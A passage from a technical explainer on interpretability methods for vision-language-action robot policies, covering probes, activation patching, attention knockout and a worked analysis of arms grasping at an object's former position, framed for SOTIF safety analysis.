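The waypoints are better evidence of what drives the arm, since the network calculates them from the same tokens whose internal states the action model reads. But editing the waypoints' coordinates would not change the arm's movement, because the action model doesn't use them. An experimenter would have to overwrite the latent vectors or the internal states and see whether the text, waypoints and movement change together. Huang and colleagues instead trained the model without the verbalizer's loss. Its average score on three benchmarks of questions about robot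 tasks fell from 52.8 to 48.5, so the loss is useful for training, regardless of how well the text explains the movement.

### Speed, labels and errors from the interface

Written reasoning takes time. Huang and colleagues estimate that robots and cars need to make 1 to 15 decisions per second, whereas long reasoning can take several seconds per decision. With Karnik and colleagues' steering, Alpamayo 1.5 needed 2.27 seconds per step on a data-center processor. A car travelling at 15 meters per second covers 34 meters in that time. Fast-ThinkAct reduced the delay by up to 89.3% compared with earlier reasoning policies, but it did so by computing the action without using readable text.

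Another way to save time is to reason only at some steps. *ThinkingVLA* lets its policy skip reasoning selectively, and *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) proposes reasoning only when the task's estimated complexity requires it. An analyst has no plan to check at the steps where the policy skips reasoning. *Fast ECoT* also tried letting the robot act while the reasoning was still being updated. This variant was generally less faithful, probably because the text described an earlier moment than the one the robot was acting in.

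The readable output also needs training labels. Fast-ThinkAct's training data included about 1.3 million labeled paths for robots with one arm and 92,000 for robots with two. To label the two-armed paths, one model found the grippers in the first frame, and another tracked them through the video. Such labels can contain the models' errors. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps a policy only when its labels are reliable and relevant to the action. It attributes failures partly to labels that match words to the wrong things in the image.

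The interface can also cause failures that a direct policy would not have, as wrong reasoning did in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that written reasoning can make stronger VLA models worse, and examines whether a policy could produce explanations without depending on them to act. Errors in the text would not affect such a policy's actions, but the text would no longer be part of what causes those actions.

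An interface can also fail by omitting information. Suppose the user asks for the blue mug, the planning stage outputs "pick up the mug", and the arm picks up a red one. The subtask matches the request but omits the color, and the arm did pick up a mug. The developer has to specify which stage must keep track of the color before anyone can assign the error to the planning stage or the action stage.

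## Testing what information the network holds and what its actions depend on

When a policy outputs only movements, an engineer has no subtask to check but can still record and overwrite the policy's activations. That is enough to distinguish the two policies that packed the spoon and ignored the pepper, whose test records were identical. Policy A's backbone lost the second sentence of the instruction, while policy B's represented it. The engineer can give each policy many instructions, half naming the pepper in the second sentence and half naming a carrot, and compare the activations that the action expert receives. These activations don't depend on the second object in policy A, but they do in policy B, even though the robot's movements stay the same.

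### Three functional tests

This comparison needs no boundary between perception and planning. It tests a function, whichever part of the network performs it. An analyst can put three such tests to a failed rollout:

| Test | Question | A "no" resembles | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Do the activations contain the relevant fact, such as which object the user named? | A perception insufficiency | A detector's output goes to the planner, but encoded information may have no effect |
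| Used | Does the choice of action depend on that fact? | A planning insufficiency | There is no separate plan to compare with a requirement |
| Executed | Does the robot carry out the chosen motion adequately? | An actuation insufficiency | The network also generates the motion, so the motors may be working perfectly |

Policy A fails the "encoded" test, and policy B passes it but fails the "used" test. A policy that reached for the pepper and dropped it would fail only in execution.

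A policy should ignore some of the facts its activations encode, such as the color of the tablecloth. An unused fact therefore counts as an insufficiency only if the analyst can identify a requirement that depends on it, such as picking up the object the user names.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that actions also feed back into the next representation. An analyst therefore cannot run the tests in a fixed order, as with the stages of a car's driving system. If a clumsy grasp pushes a mug behind a box, the next activations may no longer contain the mug's position, which looks like a failure of perception.

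### Linear probes

Analysts usually test whether a fact is encoded with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that they fit to recorded activations. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which studies π0.5, gives the basic form:

φ(z) = wᵀz + b

A linear probe computes φ(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations at one layer, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. To build a probe for the distance between the gripper and a mug, the analyst runs the policy in a simulator and records z and the true distance. The analyst then chooses w and b so that φ(z) is close to the true distance, and tests the probe on recordings not used for fitting. For a category, such as the object named in the instruction, the probe has one formula per object and picks the object with the highest score.

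Probes are deliberately simple because a more powerful one might compute the distance itself from image content in the activations. Its success would then be poor evidence that the policy had computed the distance.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fits probes to MolmoBot, an open-weight VLA model. MolmoBot's backbone receives no joint state, so it has to infer positions from the camera images. In simulated houses not used to fit the probes, they accounted for 92% of the variation in the gripper's position and 75% in the target object's position.

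The policy encoded the distance to the target in two ways. One probe read distances below 15 centimeters with an error of about 1.3 centimeters, and another read distances from 15 to 70 centimeters with an error of about 3.6 centimeters. Erasing the directions that the long-range probe used made long-range readings much less accurate, while short-range readings remained good. An engineer looking for a single distance estimate in this policy could therefore find a correct one and miss the one that matters for the grasp.

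A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the fact it is meant to detect. In ordinary rollouts, a probe for contact between gripper and object was right 91.3% of the time. But contact usually occurs at a certain point in the task, so the probe might have been relying on timing. To test this, the experimenters moved the object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp, and the probe still did much better than chance.

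The same kind of check gave a different result for the phase of the task. When the experimenters froze the arm while it was reaching, the probe's reading shifted toward "grasp", and the share of steps in which the policy commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. The policy had apparently learned to treat a motionless arm as a cue to grasp.

The network may not use a fact to choose its action, even when the probe reads that fact correctly. For example, the content of a word can persist in the residual stream without any later layer using it. One way to check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the behavior changes. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did this with probes for the robot's actions. They also found that instructions are easy to decode in all five VLA models they studied, but four of the five give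 vision more weight whenever the scene alone reveals the goal.

### A target that the policy encodes but does not choose

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined probes with a behavioral test of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They kept the scene the same and changed the target in the instruction to another visible, reachable object, for example from ketchup to milk. In the LIBERO-Object suite, π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials and for the new one in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7 went for the original target in 96.5% of trials and for the new one in 1.3%. The results on real robots were similar.

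However, the probes identified the newly named target with close to 100% accuracy, both before and after fine-tuning on robot data. Jiang and colleagues fitted them to the average activations of the instruction tokens at each layer, using 60 combinations of scene and target from LIBERO-Object and 36 from the real robot, and held out some of the samples for testing.

This rules out the explanation that the backbone lost the target's name in the layers examined. It doesn't show that the network linked the word "milk" to the carton in the image, because the tokens that the probe reads include the name itself, which is enough to tell "milk" from "ketchup". In one example, the instruction had changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the tokens for the new target still attended mainly to the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. An analyst who applies the "encoded" test therefore has to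 state precisely which fact is being tested. The probes tested only for "the user named the milk", which is a different fact from "the object the user named is on the left".

Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5 represents the instruction. Activations for the same target clustered together before fine-tuning, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered by scene. The probes remained accurate throughout, so their accuracy did not reveal this change. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the change causes the wrong choices.

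π0.5's actions do depend on some aspect of the instruction, but very little on the noun that identifies the target. On the same suite, with success still judged by the original task, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success from 98.2% to 64.9%. Replacing only the object names with random nouns reduced it to 96.6%.

The study also tests execution, because it counts committed attempts separately from completed tasks. In simulation, π0.5 completed the task with the original target in 69.5% of trials, so about a fifth of its attempts at that object failed. On the real robot, it attempted the new target in 10.8% of trials and completed the task in 5.8%. Even with perfect execution, most of the real-robot trials would still have failed, because the arm was going to the wrong object.

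### Activation patching and its approximation

A probe only reads activations. To find out whether an action depends on them, an experimenter has to change them. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the policy on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "the left plate" and "the right plate", and saves the activations. Wulff and Cangelosi call the original input clean and the altered one corrupted. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites the activation a at layer ℓ with the one from the clean run:

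AcP(ℓ) = M(a ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt)

M is a number that describes the output, such as the error in the predicted motion. If M is an error, a negative result means restoring the clean activation improved the prediction. The layer then carries at least part of the difference between "left" and "right" that affects the predicted motion.

Every layer and token position requires another run, which is expensive in a large model. *Attribution patching* estimates the same effect from a gradient:

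AP(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt)ᵀ · ∇M

The gradient ∇M, taken at the corrupted activation, shows how M would respond to a tiny change in each number. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the activations estimates how much M would change, assuming that M keeps changing at the same rate. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute these estimates for the entire network. But if the response curves or levels off, an estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

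The choice of which tokens to patch matters as much as the choice of layer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow", although probes could read the visible color about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers then patched in activations from a picture of an ordinary banana. Patching only the last token, a common method for text-only models, changed the answer from the visible color to the usual one in 0% to 1% of cases. Patching every token changed it in 60% to 84% of cases.

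The second result is unsurprising, because that patch leaves the later layers with nothing from the original picture. Comparing token types is more informative. Patching the image tokens alone changed the answer in 51% to 84% of cases, while patching the text tokens changed it in at most 2%. An experimenter who patched only the last token would have concluded that these layers hardly matter.

Patching a robot policy can also move the robot in the direction opposite to the edit. In MolmoBot, the experimenters altered activations in the action expert so that they encoded a wrist angle 20 or 40 degrees from the true one. The policy turned the wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit, much as it would to correct a real deviation. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls an edit like this a change to the policy's belief about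 its state. Edits to the gripper command instead changed the action directly. Both quantities pass the "used" test, but someone who expected the wrist to follow the edit might have mistaken the wrist result for a failed experiment.

### Changing the instruction in five ways

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both patching methods to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They corrupted the instructions in five ways:

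- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- replacing an object with one that appears in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction

According to the attribution estimates, reversing directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, even though the object's absence made the task impossible. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to changes in verbs than in nouns, while GR00T N1.7 was somewhat more sensitive to changes in nouns.

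The layers where the effects appeared also differed between the two models. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were largest in roughly the first ten of the expert's 32 layers, with directional words standing out at layers 3, 5 and 7. The effects rose and fell in a regular pattern matching the layers where the expert draws on the backbone. In π0.5, the estimated effects were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and again after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to the architecture as a hypothesis because the two models differ in other ways.

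They also measured how much each corruption changed the activations overall, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, it compares two sets of activations X and Y for the same inputs, after shifting each set so that its average is zero:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is 1 if the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both sets of activations, and lower if the patterns differ. For most corruptions in GR00T N1.7, larger causal effects went with larger changes in CKA. The exception was corrupting directional words, which had some of the largest effects on the predicted motion but changed the activations comparatively little. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that words such as "left" and "right" lie close together in the model's representation because they occur in similar contexts. They found no clear mismatch of this kind in π0.5. The GR00T N1.7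 result suggests that a safety monitor that detects only large changes in the activations could miss a small one with a large effect on the motion.

Attribution patching was a good substitute for activation patching in only one of the models. Across the layers that Wulff and Cangelosi tested with both methods, the correlation between the results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed directions in π0.5, the effect at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 was close to zero according to attribution patching but strongly negative according to activation patching. Much of the layer-by-layer analysis of π0.5 therefore relies on a method that did not work well for that model, although early layers were also important in the activation patching results.

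All of these effects are changes in the flow-matching loss on recorded steps from LIBERO-10, and the policy never controlled a robot, real or simulated. The loss compares the predicted action with the original demonstration, so if "left" becomes "right" in the instruction, the prediction will depart from the demonstration whether the policy obeys the new instruction or is confused by it. The experiment therefore shows that language influences the predicted action, but not that the policy interprets it correctly. It also cannot show whether a given increase in loss corresponds to the gripper going to the other plate or moving by a millimeter.

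### Blocking the routes between tokens

*Attention knockout* leaves the activations themselves alone and prevents one group of tokens from reading another. *VLA-Trace* does this by adding a mask B to the attention formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B) · V

QKᵀ/√d contains a score for every pair of tokens, the softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and V holds the content to be mixed. B is 0 for permitted pairs and minus infinity for blocked pairs, which gives blocked pairs zero weight. If the robot fails only when a particular route is blocked, its success depended on that route.

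The experimenters tested π0.5 and OpenVLA, an older VLA model that outputs action tokens one at a time. They ran 200 episodes per suite and blocked the routes in all layers at once. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and blocked route | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, from image to action | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
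| π0.5, from text to action | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, between image and text, and from text to action | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, from image to action | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA, from text to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Blocking π0.5's access to the image during action generation reduced its success on LIBERO-10 from 93.5% to 0%. When its access to the text was blocked instead, it still succeeded in 39.0% of episodes there and in at least 96.5% on the other three suites. π0.5 does need language on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the goal. Blocking the direct route from text to action did not reduce success on that suite, but blocking the exchange between image and text reduced it to 11.5%. The instruction evidently reaches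 the actions through the image tokens, which incorporate its content before the action expert processes them.

Even the drop to 39.0% on LIBERO-10 is not mainly due to the words of the instruction. The blocked text also included a marker at the beginning and a line break at the end. π0.5 succeeded in 86.0% of episodes with only the instruction words blocked, and in 57.5% with only the marker and line break blocked. These two tokens contain no words, though they may carry information from other tokens.

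A knockout can do more than remove information. Blocking the exchange between image and text made π0.5 fail every LIBERO-10 episode, but when the action expert was also blocked from reading the text, success rose to 71.5%. Blocking another route should not have helped if the policy had failed because it lacked information. More plausibly, text tokens processed without the image had activations unlike any in training, which misled the action expert.

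With both routes blocked, the instruction has almost no way to influence the actions, so the 71.5% success rate suggests that the robot can identify the task from the scene alone in much of LIBERO-10. It can't do this in LIBERO-Goal, where success was 10.5%, about what it would achieve by guessing among ten tasks.

OpenVLA, by contrast, failed in every episode of every suite without access to the text, but still succeeded in 44.0% of the Spatial episodes without direct access to the image. Its text tokens come after the image tokens and can take in their content, so these tokens also give OpenVLA some information about the scene. The blocked text includes the fixed question that surrounds the instruction, so the failures don't show how much OpenVLA needs the instruction itself.

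The experimenters located dependencies more precisely by blocking a route in only a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking a single layer is often not enough, because information can bypass it through the residual stream. On LIBERO-10, blocking the image at the most sensitive depth reduced π0.5's success rate to 4.0%, while blocking the text at any depth left the rate close to normal. OpenVLA was sensitive to blocking across a broader range of layers.

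*VLA-Trace* describes attention knockout as a test of necessity and warns against equating the failures it induces with natural ones. When a robot knocks over a glass in dim light, none of its attention routes have been blocked, so showing that the policy needs a route does not establish that the route caused the failure.

### Hidden objects and edited prompts

The same study also changed the policies' inputs, in one experiment by covering parts of the camera images. Painting over the target objects in the background color reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-10 from 75.0% to 0%. Success was 19.6% with black patches and 47.2% with a coarse mosaic. Black patches and mosaics may have done less harm because they still show roughly where an object is. The normal rate of 75.0% is well below the 93.5% in the knockout experiment, so it makes sense to compare results only within each experiment.

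Painting over the gripper reduced π0.5's success by an average of 52.9 percentage points across the four suites, but painting over the rest of the robot reduced it by only 7.0. This supports the conclusion from Suh and colleagues' experiments that π0.5 uses the image of the arm largely to locate its gripper. By contrast, hiding the whole robot reduced OpenVLA's success by 69.4 points, more than hiding the target objects did (47.8).

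The experimenters also replaced object names in seven LIBERO-10 instructions. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced π0.5's success rate from 75% to 30%, and changing "book" to "mug" reduced it from 90% to 30%. Changing "tomato sauce" to "ketchup" barely affected it (55% and 60%). If success still means completing the original task, the robot was ignoring the edit in the last case. The lower rates are harder to interpret, because a robot would fail the original task whether it followed the new instruction or just stopped. To tell these apart, the experimenters would have to record which object the arm approached, as Jiang and colleagues did.

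### Four types of failure in vision-language models

The "used" test groups several kinds of failure together. A network may encode an object but still fail to retrieve its color or misjudge how it relates to another object. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated such cases in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images and does not control a robot. They used 500 questions for each of seven operations, such as selecting an object or relating two objects in space. Annotations marked the part of the image each question was about.

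At each layer, they intervened in three ways. They replaced the tokens of the relevant object with the average image token, blocked the answer from attending to the object, or switched off the feedforward computation, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. After each intervention, they measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell, and compared questions the model had answered correctly with those it had answered wrongly. They distinguish four types of failure:

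- *Grounding failure* occurs when the model has to select an object. Replacing the object's tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.975 when the model had been right and by only 0.489 when it had been wrong, so the wrong answers relied less on the object.
- *Reasoning failure* occurs in questions about relations that take several steps. Here the wrong answers relied slightly more on the object than the right ones (1.116 and 0.894). The difference was clearest when the experimenters blocked attention in the late layers.
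- *Attribute extraction failure* occurs when the model checks or names a property. It relied on the object to a similar degree whether it was right or wrong, and the two cases differed mainly in the feedforward computation at the answer.
- *Language-prior dominance* occurs when the model chooses between alternatives or filters objects by an attribute. The object's tokens mattered little. When the experimenters replaced the images with plain gray or noise, the model kept 66.4% of its original accuracy on filtering questions and 51.1% on choices.

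The interventions measure only how much the answer depends on the object, so a grounding failure would look the same whether the model failed to encode the object or encoded it well and then ignored it. A probe on the object's tokens could help separate the two cases.

These patterns may not hold for the backbone of a particular robot. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the interventions on another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, only the pattern for attribute extraction clearly reappeared. The differences between right and wrong answers disappeared for selecting and relating objects, perhaps because LLaVA's image encoder separates neighboring objects less sharply. To use the method on a VLA model, an analyst would also need a substitute for the probability of the correct answer, since a robot can pick up the same mug with many action chunks.

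## A worked case: an arm that reaches for an object's old position

A policy that completes more than 90% of LIBERO tasks may still reach for the place where an object used to be. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a task in which a robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the bottle was removed, the arm closed its gripper on air at the usual place. When alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm picked up the soup. Several groups have since studied this failure, some by looking inside the network, so an analyst can try to trace it through every link of the chain in ISO 21448.

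### How far the object has to move

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, changes one feature of a LIBERO task at a time. In its main position test, the target trades places with another object and the instruction stays the same. On the benchmark's leaderboard, OpenVLA and π0 complete none of these tasks, and π0.5 completes between 8% and 38%, depending on the suite.

Grant and colleagues describe this as failure after a shift of a few centimeters. In their one example at that scale, they moved the basket five centimeters and the policy put the soup on the floor. But the swaps are larger. According to *RHO* (2026), the target in the Object suite moves about 16 centimeters along one axis, and another object takes its old place.

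Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, measured the effect of distance by moving only the target, with 200 rollouts per distance and direction. π0.5 succeeded in every rollout with the target in its usual place, but its success rate fell to about 91% with the target moved 7 centimeters, 60% at 14, 9% at 28 and 0% at 35. Half of the rollouts at 35 centimeters were impossible for any policy, but π0.5 failed the other half too.

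A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives milder results. When the layout of objects changed, success fell from 97.1% to 77.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, and from 94.2% to 70.4% for π0. Some of these changes only added distracting objects, which did little harm to π0. Moving the target did much more harm, so the average understates the effect of position.

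Newer policies succeed more often on the swaps in LIBERO-PRO. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5, VPP2 (from *Video Prediction Policy 2*, 2026), and the smaller version of Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| VPP2 | 54 | 58 | 37 | 20 |
| RageVLA s1 | 53 | 94 | 36 | 51 |

*PREM* (2026) raised π0.5's average from 25.7% to 43.1% by adding a memory. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all types of change, but acknowledges that its method does not solve large rearrangements on its own.

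The training data make it easy to memorize positions. *ManipScope* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Object places each object at random within a 5-by-5-centimeter square, and that the target stands in one of two positions across all ten tasks. A policy can therefore learn to associate an object's name with a position rather than with the object. RageVLA's training data included more than 130,000 simulated demonstrations, most of them with rearranged scenes. It succeeded in 86.5% of rollouts when the target had moved 28 centimeters in one direction, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. However, RageVLA also receives a list of objects and their positions from a separate perception module, and Singh and Kanjilal did not test the two changes separately.

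### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy looks for the object or repeats a memorized path. They ran a policy on task A and saved its activations at every step. Then they gave it scene B with the instruction for task B, and at each step t they overwrote the activations H at chosen layers ℓ with those from task A:

H(B, t, ℓ) ← H(A, t, ℓ)

The experiment extends activation patching from a single prediction to a whole rollout. The researchers overwrote activations in the last two of the 18 layers of π0.5's action expert, for all 50 action tokens, and left the image and instruction tokens unchanged. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task would use scene B to find the object, while one with a memorized path would repeat the movement from task A.

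To score a rollout, they compared the action aₜ under injection with the actions in ordinary rollouts of both tasks:

Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

The cosine is 1 if two actions point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A positive Δₜ therefore means that the robot moved more as it would in task A. The override rate leaves out near-ties:

override rate = Pr[ Δₜ > 0.05 given that |Δₜ| > 0.05 ]

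The rate was 99.6% for π0.5 over 1,968 episodes, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a small VLA model with 450 million parameters. The robot almost never completed task B, even with the models that had lower override rates. It did so in 2.6% of episodes with π0.5 and in none with the other two. Injection can therefore make the robot fail at one task without making it complete the other.

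The override depends on the content of the injected activations. When Grant and colleagues instead injected random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, the override rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes, about what chance would give.

Leaving out ties changes the results substantially for some models. A tie can occur because both tasks call for a similar movement at that moment, or because the injected movement resembles neither task's movement. The second column below includes every step and counts any positive Δₜ as an override.

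| Model | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Only 0.3% of steps in π0.5 are ties, so including them doesn't change its result. X-VLA, another VLA model, looks almost completely overridden until ties are included. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the second column also measures gripper velocity instead of the action. Only 5.6% of steps in GR00T N1.5 are ties, so most of its drop must come from the change of measure or from using 180 episodes instead of 270.

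SmolVLA's scoring has no tie band. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to the way its two parts alternate, but the intervention was also weaker, because they could replace only what one component of each layer adds to the residual stream. The rest of the stream passed through unchanged.

An episode can also count as overridden when the steps are out of order. Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps before injecting them into three versions of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned themselves, and 70.4% to 83.3% of episodes still counted as overridden. A robot that performs the steps of task A in random order is not carrying out task A. Comparing whole paths is a stricter test, and by that test the π0.5 rollouts were closer to task A in 90.7% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial.

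The 99.6% figure is less informative than it looks, because the injection prevents the policy from using scene B. Once both final layers carry recorded activations, no later layer reads the image or the instruction. Grant and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this fixes the expert's predictions, and that with the same starting noise the injected policy outputs exactly the recorded action. A policy that located every object perfectly would also repeat task A under these conditions. The same problem affects their finding that the override rate stayed at 100% whether they fine-tuned π0.5 on 168 demonstrations or 1,693.

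A partial injection is more informative because scene B can still influence the result. Grant and colleagues mixed the recorded and current activations in different proportions. With 25% recorded activations, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and with 50%, 34 did. The recorded activations evidently carry a strong signal about where to move, but this does not show where the signal comes from in an ordinary rollout.

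### The same injection on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. For the injection, they used two of these tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one.

With injected activations from the stacking task and an instruction about the toy, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 rollouts. With injected activations from the toy task and an instruction to stack the blocks, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy first, but failed to grasp the soft material and turned to something else. The arm never performed the wrong task in 49 rollouts without injection, and did so once in 48 rollouts with random activations.

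They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts, the arm still grasped and released at the recorded position. It closed on air if nothing was there and picked up another block if one was there. When two blocks had traded places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

This demonstrates the failure vividly, but replaying recorded motor commands would have produced the same result. The result without injection is more telling, because the same policy reached the displaced object when given the ordinary instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations tie the arm to the old coordinates. On this robot, then, the experiment did not reproduce the natural failure it was meant to explain.

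### Which part selects the goal

Grant and colleagues propose that the vision-language part of a VLA model selects the goal and the action expert generates a motion toward fixed coordinates. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place and gave an override rate of 78.6%. Injecting them into the vision-language part gave an override rate of 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled until time ran out.

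The expert's half of this division is partly true by design, because only the expert outputs actions. The evidence about goals comes from Grant and colleagues, who replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length in a LIBERO-Goal scene with ten possible tasks. They then calculated a single direction from the difference between the true instruction and the filler, and added it to the instruction tokens at an early layer of the backbone.

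| Input to π0.5 | Chosen task completed (of 150) |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler only | 12 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 |

The edit restored the goal without any instruction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. These results are good evidence that the backbone can determine which task the robot performs. The experimenters did not test whether such an edit can override a conflicting instruction.

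The experimenters derive a rule for diagnosing failures from these results. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the vision-language part. Under this rule, reaching for an old position is a failure of the expert. But the rule is based on failures that the experimenters caused themselves.

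### From injected to ordinary failures

The main objection to the whole approach is that nobody injects activations into a robot in normal use. Injected activations also differ from natural ones. At the first of the two layers, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of natural activations. Random activations are at least as far outside that range and do not redirect the arm, so being unusual is not enough to produce the override. However, this does not show how injection relates to what the arm does when somebody moves a mug.

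Grant and colleagues offer some evidence for that connection from rollouts without injection. In one LIBERO-10 task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighboring groups. X-VLA failed on the same 25. These results fit a policy that depends on exact coordinates. The researchers report only success, not where the arm went, so the results would also fit a policy whose camera view was blocked in those layouts.

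They also changed the object's name in the instruction and found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up. But every task in LIBERO-Object ends at the basket, so the gripper's final position is weak evidence of which object the arm went for. They count the LIBERO-PRO results as confirming their prediction, since a policy tied to coordinates should fail when objects move, but a policy that cannot detect where the object went should fail too.

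Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) supply much of the missing evidence because they started from ordinary failures. They ran six VLA models on five LIBERO-Object tasks after swapping the positions of the target and another object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the models, it closed almost exclusively at the target's old position. With π0.5 it usually did too, but that model reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts.

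To find out what draws the arm to the old position, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model moved the arm to where the scene's original target stood, whatever the instruction. The three π-family models moved it to where the newly named object had stood in training, though π0.5 did so in most rollouts rather than all. This can be consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went for the original target after such a change. If the target stands in one of only two places across the suite, the new object's training position is often where the original target now stands.

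Zhang and colleagues then separately blocked the two routes from instruction to action that *VLA-Trace* had tested in π0.5, one through the image tokens and one directly to the action expert. They used a stricter count that excludes positions where another task's target had been during training, since an arm might go there from memory.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object (of 200) |
|---|---|
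| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct from the instruction | 64 |

Blocking the direct route also nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the old position. The policy therefore uses the object's visible position, but the instruction's direct influence often outweighs it. With the direct route blocked and every object in its usual place, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 rollouts. Tests with this layout don't reveal the conflict because both routes lead the arm to the same place.

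Side effects of the knockout are unlikely to explain why the arm got better at finding moved objects while its ordinary performance stayed intact. The larger gap in the evidence is that the arm still missed the moved object in 136 of 200 rollouts, so the direct route cannot be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues turned the finding into a correction that needs no retraining. At each step of flow matching, they adjust the predicted direction v:

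v′ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change that the object's name makes to v through the main camera's image tokens, and v_d is the change that the direct route makes. The correction strengthens v_g and removes v_d. Success after a swap rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on the Object suite, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

An existing method that strengthens the whole instruction had a very different effect on some objects, reducing the number of times π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup from 21 of 50 to 5. The arm mostly grasped the butter instead, which now stood where the soup had been. An engineer who had concluded that the policy was ignoring language would have chosen this method and made the arm reach for the old position more often.

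### The SOTIF entry

The following entry is for π0.5 after fine-tuning on LIBERO, in tasks where it must fetch a named object.

| Link | Entry | Evidence | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The object stands well away from its training position | Success falls to about 60% at 14 cm and 9% at 28 cm | That similar distances matter for other tasks and on real robots |
| Functional insufficiency | The remembered position often outweighs the visible one | Blocking the direct route raises reaches from 29 to 64 of 200 | Where the network stores the remembered position, and what causes the remaining misses |
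| Output insufficiency | Action chunks lead to the old position | The gripper usually first closes there | Which chunk commits the arm |
| Hazardous behavior | The arm grasps whatever is at the old position | Simulated arms pick up the wrong object | That the contact would exceed a safety limit |
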